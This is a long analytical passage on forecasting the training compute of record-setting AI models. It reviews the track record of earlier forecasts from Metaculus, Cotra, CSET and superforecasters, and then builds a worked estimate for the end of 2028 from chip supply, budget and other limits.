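The participants' history of the record implied higher probabilities of slow growth than most of them gave. Two of the five two-year periods they examined had no tenfold rise. The years from 2019 to 2024 contain two separate two-year periods, so if each had a 40 per cent chance of lacking a tenfold rise, the chance that at least one lacked it was 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent. The same method gives a 36 per cent chance of at least one period without a doubling, and an 84 to 96 per cent chance of at least one without a 32-fold rise.

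Breaking up the question changed little. Only one participant recorded a complete set of probabilities both before and after the exercise, and those probabilities moved from 20, 60 and 85 per cent to 25, 60 and 90. The participant who multiplied explicit factors to get 16-fold growth in two years did worse than most, giving only a 40 per cent probability to a period without eightfold growth. The participant who gave this the highest probability had reasoned that growth would slow unless extra compute became much more valuable.

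### Forecasts on Metaculus

In January 2019 Metaculus asked whether anyone would train an AI with Avogadro's number of operations, about 6.02 × 10^23, before the end of the year (*Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations*, 2019). The 68 forecasters gave it a 70 per cent chance, but it did not happen. The threshold was four times AlphaGo Zero's total. At OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, the record would have passed it by the middle of 2018, so the forecasters were allowing for a slowdown but underestimated it. Megatron-Turing was the first of the main record holders to pass the threshold, 21 months after the deadline.

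Four numerical forecasts from Metaculus can also be compared with their results. *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* is the main series on record training compute. *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022) covers one model, and *What will the most expensive AI training run be* covers cost. *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer* (2021) covers the fastest machine on a list published in November 2022.

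| Question | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Result | Median ÷ result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record compute, first date (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 to 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4's compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.62 |
| Cost of the largest run ($ million) | 128 | 60 to 214 | 178 | 0.72 |
| Fastest supercomputer (10^18 FLOP/s) | 1.34 | 1.06 to 1.58 | 1.1 | 1.22 |

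All four results fell in the middle half of the forecast, where a well-calibrated crowd would expect about two to fall. That looks good, though some forecasters may have seen leaked details about GPT-4, because that question stayed open until the end of 2023, nine months after the model came out.

The series on the record has one other resolved value, 31,700 petaFLOP/s-days (2.7 × 10^24 FLOP). This is slightly more than PaLM's total, which is consistent with the system being Minerva, Google's extended version of PaLM. The series also has an open forecast for a date no later than the end of 2030. Its median is 71.9 million petaFLOP/s-days (6.2 × 10^27 FLOP), and the middle half of the forecast runs from 6.1 × 10^26 to 9.5 × 10^28 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is already above the lower end of that range. If the record keeps growing 3.0-fold a year, it will pass the median in mid-2028.

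Some of the open forecasts come from very few people. In Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, forecasters predict how much compute the largest training run will use before the world economy starts growing that fast. The median was 3.7 × 10^29 FLOP with seven forecasters and 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP, about 15 times as high, with eight.

The track record also omits some questions. The forecast on a Metaculus (2024) question about a training run of 10^26 FLOP stood at 90 per cent when the site annulled the question in January 2025, the month before Grok 3 passed that threshold.

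Forecasters have tended to expect hardware to improve faster than it did. In *When will the first exaflop performer appear?* (Greg, 2017), 81 people expected a computer capable of 10^18 operations per second by August 2020. The first one arrived in May 2022.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found the same bias in a larger set of questions. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters overestimated progress on computing hardware and underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, so the forecasters were overconfident as well as optimistic. The hardware questions are indirect evidence about training runs because they covered chip price-performance and the world's top supercomputers,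 which mostly run scientific simulations.

Prieto also scored 34 questions from the separate AI site that Metaculus ran in 2019 and 2020, where a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts made predictions. On questions with numerical answers, their average score was 1.77, compared with 0.70 in the later tournament (higher is better). Their forecasts showed no sign of bias towards fast or slow progress, although only 11 questions were numerical.

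### Two forecasts that growth would stop

Hadshar quotes a forecaster who recalled Ryan Carey's 2018 argument about rising costs as implying a $200 billion training run within five or six years. The upper limits in the workshop's notes were about $20 billion for a run by a technology company and $200 billion for one by a government.

Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended long before developers reached those limits. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, less than 1/4,000 of the company limit. A budget ceiling gives the latest date by which growth must slow, but growth may slow much earlier.

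Lohn and Musser, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined whether money, chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would limit the same trend. They started with the price of renting Google's TPUs, about $450 per petaFLOP/s-day at full speed. At that price, the trend implied that a training run would cost $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would still exceed GDP by May 2027.

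For chips, they estimated that 35 million AI processors reached data centres each year and lasted three years. Each performed 1.63 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. If one developer used all of them for three years, the total would be:

35 million × 3 × 1.63 × 10^14 FLOP/s × (3 × 365 × 86,400 s) ≈ 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP

The trend would reach that total in December 2025. Lohn and Musser argued that growth had to slow well before then, and it did. The record at the end of 2025 was Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 3,200 times lower than the trend implied. Growth had already fallen below the trend before the CSET report came out. The trend implied just over a million petaFLOP/s-days by the end of 2021, when Megatron-Turing held the record with about 10,000.

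Lohn and Musser greatly overestimated the number of chips. Nvidia got 37 per cent of its revenue from data centres, so they assumed that 37 per cent of its chips went there, although they acknowledged that data-centre chips cost far more than gaming chips. They also left out future improvements in chip speed, which lowered their estimate of total computing power. These two large errors partly cancelled out. Their estimated stock of chips would deliver 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s, about twice the 8 × 10^21 FLOP/s that the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would deliver at 40 per cent utilisation.

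A tenfold error in the number of chips would have moved the forecast date by only a year, because the trend was growth of more than tenfold a year. Forecasts of slower growth are more sensitive to such errors. At 3.0-fold a year, a tenfold error in a ceiling moves the date by just over two years.

The report's outlook for the years after the slowdown was too pessimistic. Lohn and Musser expected developers to turn from ever larger runs to better algorithms and specialised applications. Algorithms improved greatly, but the training compute record also rose about 1,100-fold between Megatron-Turing and Astra. Lohn and Musser wrote that coordinating processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and that some experts doubted developers could spread the work across many more of them. Developers have since gone from 4,480 GPUs for Megatron-Turing to more than 100,000 for Astra.

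Their estimate for a single model, GPT-4, was much better. Using OpenAI's equations for how compute should grow with model size, they calculated that it would need at least 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 7,600 GPUs for a year. Epoch AI's later estimate is about 243,000 petaFLOP/s-days, and leaked details of the run imply roughly 6,500 GPUs for a year.

### Spending and prices

Cotra's 2020 report has spending and operations per dollar among its inputs, and together these give the size of the largest training run. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for similar inputs, including 80 superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting. Hadshar, working with the institute, compared the superforecasters' medians with Cotra's figures.

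The table shows the product of each pair of inputs, along with the models that held the record at the time. Grok 4's cost is Epoch AI's estimate, and Gemini's comes from the price assumptions used for Astra.

| Forecast or actual run | Cost | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10^17 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4, record at the end of 2025 | $500 million | 1.0 × 10^18 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
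| Superforecasters in 2022, for the end of 2024 | $35 million | 7.0 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, record at the end of 2024 | $90 million | 5.6 × 10^17 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

Cotra's combined five-year forecast was only 20 per cent too low because two larger errors nearly cancelled. The spending input was twice Grok 4's cost, and the price-performance input was too low by a factor of two and a half.

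In 2022 Cotra revised the price input because the newest chip gave two to three times as much compute per dollar, large companies paid two to three times less than the list price, and utilisation had risen from about a third to a half. Using the midpoints of the first two ranges, I get a combined correction of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about ninefold, which raises the input from 4.0 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. With spending still at $1 billion, the forecast for 2025 would have been 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times too high. Each correction was reasonable, but together they removed the underestimate of compute per dollar that had been offsetting the high spending figure.

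The superforecasters forecast prices well but spending badly. Their 90 per cent range for the cost of the largest run at the end of 2024 was $10 million to $70 million. GPT-4 probably cost about $44 million, and OpenAI finished its base training in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, so the median forecast for 2024 was probably already out of date.

Their longer-range forecasts were much further off. Their median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 passed that amount in 2025.

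Their reasons were sensible given the evidence in 2022. Training costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years, and technology companies were cutting their budgets. DeepMind had shown that models needed more data, not just more parameters, and some forecasters thought the available text would run out. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce training costs. They gave too little weight to the possibility that developers would use those savings to train larger models.

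The price forecast was made less carefully than its accuracy suggests. Five of the eight forecasters in one team used outdated figures for chip prices, several of which came from an old version of a Wikipedia article.

The most detailed review of Cotra's inputs is Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), which draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. The review concludes that the forecast growth rates for spending and price-performance were close to the actual rates. The model omitted the growing length of training runs, and it had algorithms becoming about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3.0. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65.

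This error undermined Cotra's date for transformative AI but not the forecast of training compute, which doesn't depend on algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part they had researched least. They based their estimate of it mainly on a study of image classifiers, then assumed slower progress for more general tasks. The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that such a model can look elaborate while its answer depends on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, also criticised the model for using single values for important inputs, because this made its range of possible dates too narrow.

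The omission of run length is the more relevant error for a forecast of record training compute. Cotra's inputs imply that the compute of the largest run would grow about 2.8-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the data used for the review. If that gap lasted five years, the forecast would be 3.5 times too low.

### When does splitting a question help?

Splitting a question adds places to make mistakes. If a forecaster multiplies three parts, and each is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, provided the errors are independent. With five parts the factor is 4.7. If the errors in three parts all go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of eight. Splitting therefore helps only when a direct guess would have a larger error than this, or when there is better data on the parts than on the whole.

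Experiments with people fit this reasoning. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported that multiplying estimates of the parts made people more accurate when the answer was an extreme number that they were very unsure of. For more ordinary quantities, it often made them less accurate.

The training compute of the largest AI model is an extreme number, but a forecaster can start from the current record and estimate only the multiple by which it will grow. That multiple has been between 1 and 58 over two-year periods since 2017. Estimating it is much easier than guessing the total from nothing, and a simple trend already gives a reasonable answer. Breaking up the question will therefore probably help less than it did in the experiments where people had no idea of the answer.

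Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested whether breaking up questions helps AI forecasters. They used 500 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2025, on subjects such as regulation, court cases and the economy. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller ones whose answers would help answer it. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro then answered the main question with this extra material. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro also answered using only GPT-5's research on the main question.

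The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Splitting questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, or about 6 per cent. By comparison, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the forecaster improved it from 0.149 to 0.134 on the full set of 1,499 questions.

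When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly redrew the 500 questions at random, the forecasts that used smaller questions were more accurate 94.4 per cent of the time, which is fairly strong evidence of an improvement but slightly short of the usual statistical standard.

The improvement came from better calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't, with that score falling from 0.091 to 0.083 (higher is better). The models had tended to give "yes" too high a probability, and thinking through the smaller questions may have partly corrected this.

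The experiment can't separate the effect of splitting the question from the effect of more research. The forecasts that used smaller questions drew on several extra rounds of searching, most of it done two days later, when more news was available. A fairer comparison would have given the other forecasts the same extra research on the undivided question. The experiment also used the smaller questions as background for a judgement, whereas a compute forecast multiplies its parts, so an error in one part changes the result by the same factor.

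## What do the parts give when they are put together?

This worked example forecasts the largest training compute of any AI system published by the end of 2028. Several of its inputs are judgements, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and repeat the arithmetic.

### From chips to a first total

Each range in the table is meant to hold with 90 per cent probability.

| Factor | Low | Median | High | Uncertainty either way |
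|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run (million H100-equivalents) | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 times |
| Speed per H100-equivalent (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 times |
| Utilisation | 27% | 40% | 60% | 1.5 times |
| Duration (days) | 100 | 150 | 225 | 1.5 times |

The median number of chips is about two thirds of what Hyperion, the Meta site due in January 2028, should hold. GPT-6 Astra used about half of the computing power its site had in May 2026, so a run on half to all of Hyperion is a reasonable guess. The high figure is the 5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects at Hyperion when the site is complete. Most of the range for chips comes from uncertainty about how much of a site a run will use, since Epoch AI warns that a developer might not use a whole data centre as one training cluster. Errors in measuring a site matter less, because Epoch AI thinks its capacity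 estimates for record-setting sites are within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80 per cent of the time.

The range for speed comes mostly from numerical precision. A run entirely at 8 bits would reach the high figure, and a run entirely at 16 bits on Nvidia's Rubin chips would fall just below the low one. The range for duration is narrower than the 90 to 270 days estimated earlier because a run that starts at a new site in 2028 has to end by about October to count.

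Multiplying the medians gives:

2.5 million × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × (150 × 86,400 s) ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP

This equals the earlier ceiling for Hyperion, but only by coincidence. The run here uses fewer chips for longer.

### How the uncertainties combine

If the four factors are independent, they are unlikely to all be high or all be low at once, so the total is less uncertain than the product of the four ranges. The combined uncertainty, F, follows the same rule as for measurement errors:

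log F = √((log 2)² + (log 2)² + (log 1.5)² + (log 1.5)²), so F ≈ 3.1

The first total is then 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, with a range of 4.2 × 10^27 to 4.0 × 10^28. If the four factors were all off in the same direction, their uncertainties would multiply to 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, and the range would be 1.4 × 10^27 to 1.2 × 10^29.

Some of the inputs move together. When AI revenue grows quickly, developers raise their budgets and order more chips, and suppliers build more factories and power stations. In its 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI therefore assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in chip production and growth in data centre power.

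Duration and the number of chips should partly offset each other, because a developer that is short of chips can train for longer. Epoch AI makes the same argument, which implies a negative correlation, but its table lists plus 0.5. The sign makes a modest difference to the uncertainty in the total, which is a factor of 2.7 with a correlation of minus 0.5 and a factor of 3.5 with plus 0.5. Slow improvement in chips also makes longer runs worthwhile, and Epoch AI puts the correlation between the rate of improvement and duration at minus 0.7.

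### Applying the ceilings

The first total is the most compute a developer could probably use to train a system with the chips. The next table lowers that total to account for everything else that could limit the record.

| Step | Assumption | Central estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Product of the four factors | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Budget | Developer will pay for about 1.0 × 10^28 | 8.3 × 10^27 |
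| Data | 10% chance that a shortage halves the run | 7.7 × 10^27 |
| Parallelisability | 6% chance of losing a fifth of utilisation | 7.6 × 10^27 |
| Delay limit | At least 2 × 10^31 | 7.6 × 10^27 |
| Publication | 65% chance of an announcement in time; otherwise the record is 4 × 10^27 | 6.1 × 10^27 |

The budget limit is $5 billion for one run at 2.0 × 10^18 operations per dollar. The dollar figure is uncertain by a factor of three either way, from $1.7 billion to $15 billion. With speed and utilisation included, the limit is uncertain by a factor of 3.9.

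The median estimate falls to 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP, below the estimate for either limit alone, because the run has to satisfy whichever limit turns out to be lower. The table uses a correlation of 0.5 between supply and budget. The median would be 7.5 × 10^27 if they were independent and 1.0 × 10^28 if they were perfectly correlated. Most of the correlation comes from speed and utilisation, which raise both limits, since a faster chip does more arithmetic per site and per dollar. The rest accounts for industry-wide booms and slumps.

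The 65 per cent chance of publication comes from the earlier example of a site due to open on 1 January 2028. If the announcement comes too late or never, the record will probably belong to a run at a site like Colossus 2, which could supply about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The table uses 4 × 10^27 because the developer might not use all of that compute. Only this step allows for late openings; the low figure for chips does not.

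Sites have a mixed record of opening on time. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Stargate Abilene to reach 1.0 million H100-equivalents by November, which it did. Epoch AI also expected Meta's Prometheus to reach 1.0 million by October, but its ranking still listed the site at 0.77 million in late November. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin opened its first phase in about April 2026, a month later than Epoch AI had forecast, and its expected completion date has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Prometheus is the more worrying case because Meta also owns Hyperion.

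The final estimate is 6.1 × 10^27 FLOP, or 71 million petaFLOP/s-days, about 6.5 times Astra's total. The 90 per cent range is 1.7 × 10^27 to 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP, and the chance of a published run of at least 10^28 FLOP is about one in four. If the question is resolved using outside estimates, the central figure falls to 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP, because outsiders may be unable to estimate the compute used in the largest run. A threefold error in their estimate would widen the range to between 1.1 × 10^27 and 3.0 × 10^28 FLOP.

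### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the lower of the supply and budget limits varies as one input changes at a time, before the later steps are applied. With every input at its median, this lower limit is 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP.

| Input | Result at low value (FLOP) | Result at high value (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip (mainly precision) | 5.0 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 4.0 |
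| Money for one run | 3.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.9 |
| Utilisation | 6.7 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 2.3 |
| Chips in the run | 6.5 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 1.5 |
| Duration | 8.6 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 1.2 |

Money is by far the most uncertain input, with a ninefold range, and it can lower the forecast more than any other input. It can't raise the forecast as much, because a developer with $15 billion would run out of chips before money. Precision has a smaller range but changes the forecast slightly more overall, since it affects both limits. At the median budget, more chips or a longer run would not raise the forecast.

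Forecasters should spend less time counting chips from satellite images, since more accurate counts would barely improve this forecast, and more time finding out what share of its compute a developer gives to its largest run and at what precision it trains, which would improve it a great deal. Only the developers know that share and precision, but they could disclose the precision in one line of a technical report.

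### Weighing the result against the trend

Extending the record's growth since GPT-4, with a correction for its jumps, gave 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP for the same date. The two methods agree so closely that how they are weighted hardly affects the forecast. The weighting would matter if a forecaster preferred the long-run growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, which gave 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP.

One reasonable rule is to weight each forecast by 1 ÷ (log F)², where F is its uncertainty as a factor in either direction. The worked forecast has an F of about 3.5. If the trend has an F of 5, the worked forecast gets 62 per cent of the weight and the trend 38 per cent. An F of 5 is a low estimate for the trend, given that the record has grown anywhere from 1-fold to 58-fold over two years. Averaging the logarithms of the two forecasts with these weights gives 7.4 × 10^27 FLOP with the long-run trend and 6.0 × 10^27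 FLOP with the trend since GPT-4.

Both forecasts rely on the same estimate for Astra. The trend starts from it, and the budget limit partly reflects the share of OpenAI's spending that Astra took. The combined forecast should therefore keep a range close to the original factor of 3.5, rather than the factor of 2.7 that averaging them would give if they were independent.

Data from 2026 provide a rough check on the method. In March, the largest site held about 690,000 H100-equivalents, which could have supplied 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 110 days. Astra used 36 per cent of that. The worked forecast is 32 per cent of what Hyperion could supply in 150 days, so it assumes that developers will use the largest site about as fully as they did in 2026.

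For later dates the trend deserves more weight, because few of the sites that could host a run in 2030 are under construction yet, but it may need to be adjusted for slower growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's own spending projections into FLOP and finds that the company's research compute would grow at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. The calculation assumes that training takes a constant share of research compute, which was not true of OpenAI in 2025, but it suggests that budgets are more likely to slow growth in the record after 2028 than before.

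### Why other forecasts are higher

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated four limits on the largest run in 2030.

| Limit | Range (FLOP) | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over many US sites |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents in training |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Text, images, video and audio |
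| Delay | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | Batches that grow with the size of the model |

Together these gave about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. At the study's growth rate of fourfold a year, the equivalent figure for the end of 2028 is 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, twice the worked forecast.

The central estimate for power depends heavily on how much of its share the largest AI company uses for one training run. Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company would have a third of that and use 80 per cent of its share for one run, which is 26 per cent of the power available for AI, or about 8 gigawatts. The 80 per cent figure assumes that serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, training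 gets four units of compute for every one used to serve customers, or 80 per cent of the company's total.

A share of 26 per cent now looks far too high. Astra's GPUs equalled about 1.2 per cent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI had only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, and it needed most of its chips for customers and experiments. The argument for 80 per cent leaves out experiments.

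Chip supply, by contrast, has grown so quickly that the study's total now looks low. A 150-day run on 26 per cent of the 130 million H100-equivalents that could be sold by the end of 2027 would use 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure for 2030 but two years earlier. The study estimated what would be feasible and left open whether developers would pay for it. The worked forecast is lower mainly because it assumes developers will use a much smaller share of the chips to train one model.

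Two later Epoch AI forecasts are higher for similar reasons. Epoch AI's 2025 projection of how many models will pass each compute threshold put the first model above 10^28 FLOP in 2028 in its median scenario, 2027 in its aggressive one and 2029 or later in its conservative one. The median scenario assumed that investment in the largest training cluster would triple every year, reaching about $22 billion in 2028. Developers can raise that much, since Amazon's New Carlisle site has already cost $35 billion, including buildings, but none is known to have used a cluster that expensive for a single record-setting training run. The second forecast, *AI in 2030*, projects thousandfold growth from Grok 4, which implies roughly 4 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2028 if growth is steady.

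Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), started from GPT-4 in 2022 and assumed that training compute doubles every seven months. That gives 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 2027 and 2 × 10^28 in 2028, at a cost of about $10 billion. Part of the gap comes from the delay before a system is announced. At this growth rate, a seven-month delay like GPT-4's halves the published record, which would reduce the 2028 figure to 1 × 10^28.

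Scharre also considered what would happen if spending growth slowed as runs became more expensive. The cost of the largest run at first doubles every 9.7 months, and the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months each year. Compute then reaches 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030 instead of 2028. The same assumptions imply that between 2022 and 2028, cost doubles 5.3 times and price-performance doubles 2.9 times. Together, these 8.1 doublings raise compute from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

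That is nearly the same as the worked forecast, although the inputs differ. Scharre's slower path implies a run costing about $2 billion at 3 × 10^18 operations per dollar, while the worked forecast implies $3 billion at 2 × 10^18. Scharre called the rate of slowing arbitrary and did not offer the path as a prediction, so the agreement only weakly supports the forecast.

Romeo Dean's 2025 compute forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* is much more aggressive if a forecaster applies it to single training runs. In Dean's inputs, AI compute grows 3.4-fold a year. The largest run would reach 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2028 if it grew at that rate from Grok 4, but only 1.6 × 10^28 if it grew from Astra. The figures differ because Dean's rate would have made the record about 4.2 times as large as Grok 4 by September 2026, but Astra was only 1.9 times as large.

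Even a careful forecast can change quickly. In backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had expected a leading 2027 model to start with about 6 × 10^27 FLOP of pretraining at 8 bits. After Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models had used, he lowered his guess for Anthropic's next large run to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, moving from 8 to 16 bits accounts for a factor of two in this fourfold cut, and less hardware would account for the rest. If the new figure grew 3.0-fold in a year, it would reach 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2028.

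The last column of the next table puts the forecasts on the same date where their own figures allow it.

| Forecast | Main reason it differs | End of 2028 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Starts from Grok 4, keeps up fast growth | 4 × 10^28 |
| Dean's growth rate, from Grok 4 | Record grows as fast as total AI compute | 3.5 × 10^28 |
| Scharre, constant growth | Dates models by training | 2 × 10^28 |
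| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 26% of AI compute in one run | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Worked forecast | – | 6.1 × 10^27 |
| Scharre, slowing costs | Less money, cheaper compute | 5.8 × 10^27 |
| Nesov, with a year's growth added | 16-bit training, less hardware | 4.5 × 10^27 |

### What to watch for in 2027

The most useful evidence will arrive during 2027. The table repeats the calculation with one change at a time.

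| Observation by the end of 2027 | Input that changes | New estimate (FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next record run used almost only 8-bit arithmetic | Speed doubles | 1.2 × 10^28 | +100% |
| Anthropic's postponed run reaches 6 × 10^27 | Money doubles; record is already 6 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^27 | +50% |
| A developer commits $10 billion to one run | Money doubles | 8.1 × 10^27 | +30% |
| Hyperion is ready to open on time | Chance of publication in time rises to 90% | 7.2 × 10^27 | +20% |
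| Cloud companies cut their spending plans | Money falls by a fifth | 5.5 × 10^27 | –10% |
| Developers routinely wait 75 more days to announce | Chance of publication in time falls to 40% | 5.2 × 10^27 | –15% |
| All larger sites slip by six more months | Chance of publication in time falls to 10% | 4.3 × 10^27 | –30% |
| No published run exceeds 2 × 10^27 | Money halves; the fallback falls to 2.5 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^27 | –40% |

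Anthropic's run, due to start in January, could provide the first of this evidence. If it uses close to Nesov's 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, it would break Astra's record but change the forecast little, because the worked example already includes runs of that size in 2027. Google's Goodnight site and QTS Cedar Rapids are due in October and November, so by December satellite images should show whether the sites for 2028 are on schedule.

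Epoch AI found that five cloud companies were about to spend more than their operations bring in, so cloud companies could cut their spending. A cut would have a small effect on this forecast because builders have already started the sites that matter for 2028, but it would lower a forecast for 2030 much more.

A forecaster shouldn't multiply these changes together when they have the same cause. A record run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP and a $10 billion budget would both show that developers are willing to spend more, so counting each in full would count the same evidence twice. Delays in opening new sites and a year with few or no new records also overlap, since a developer may hold back a large run until its new site opens.
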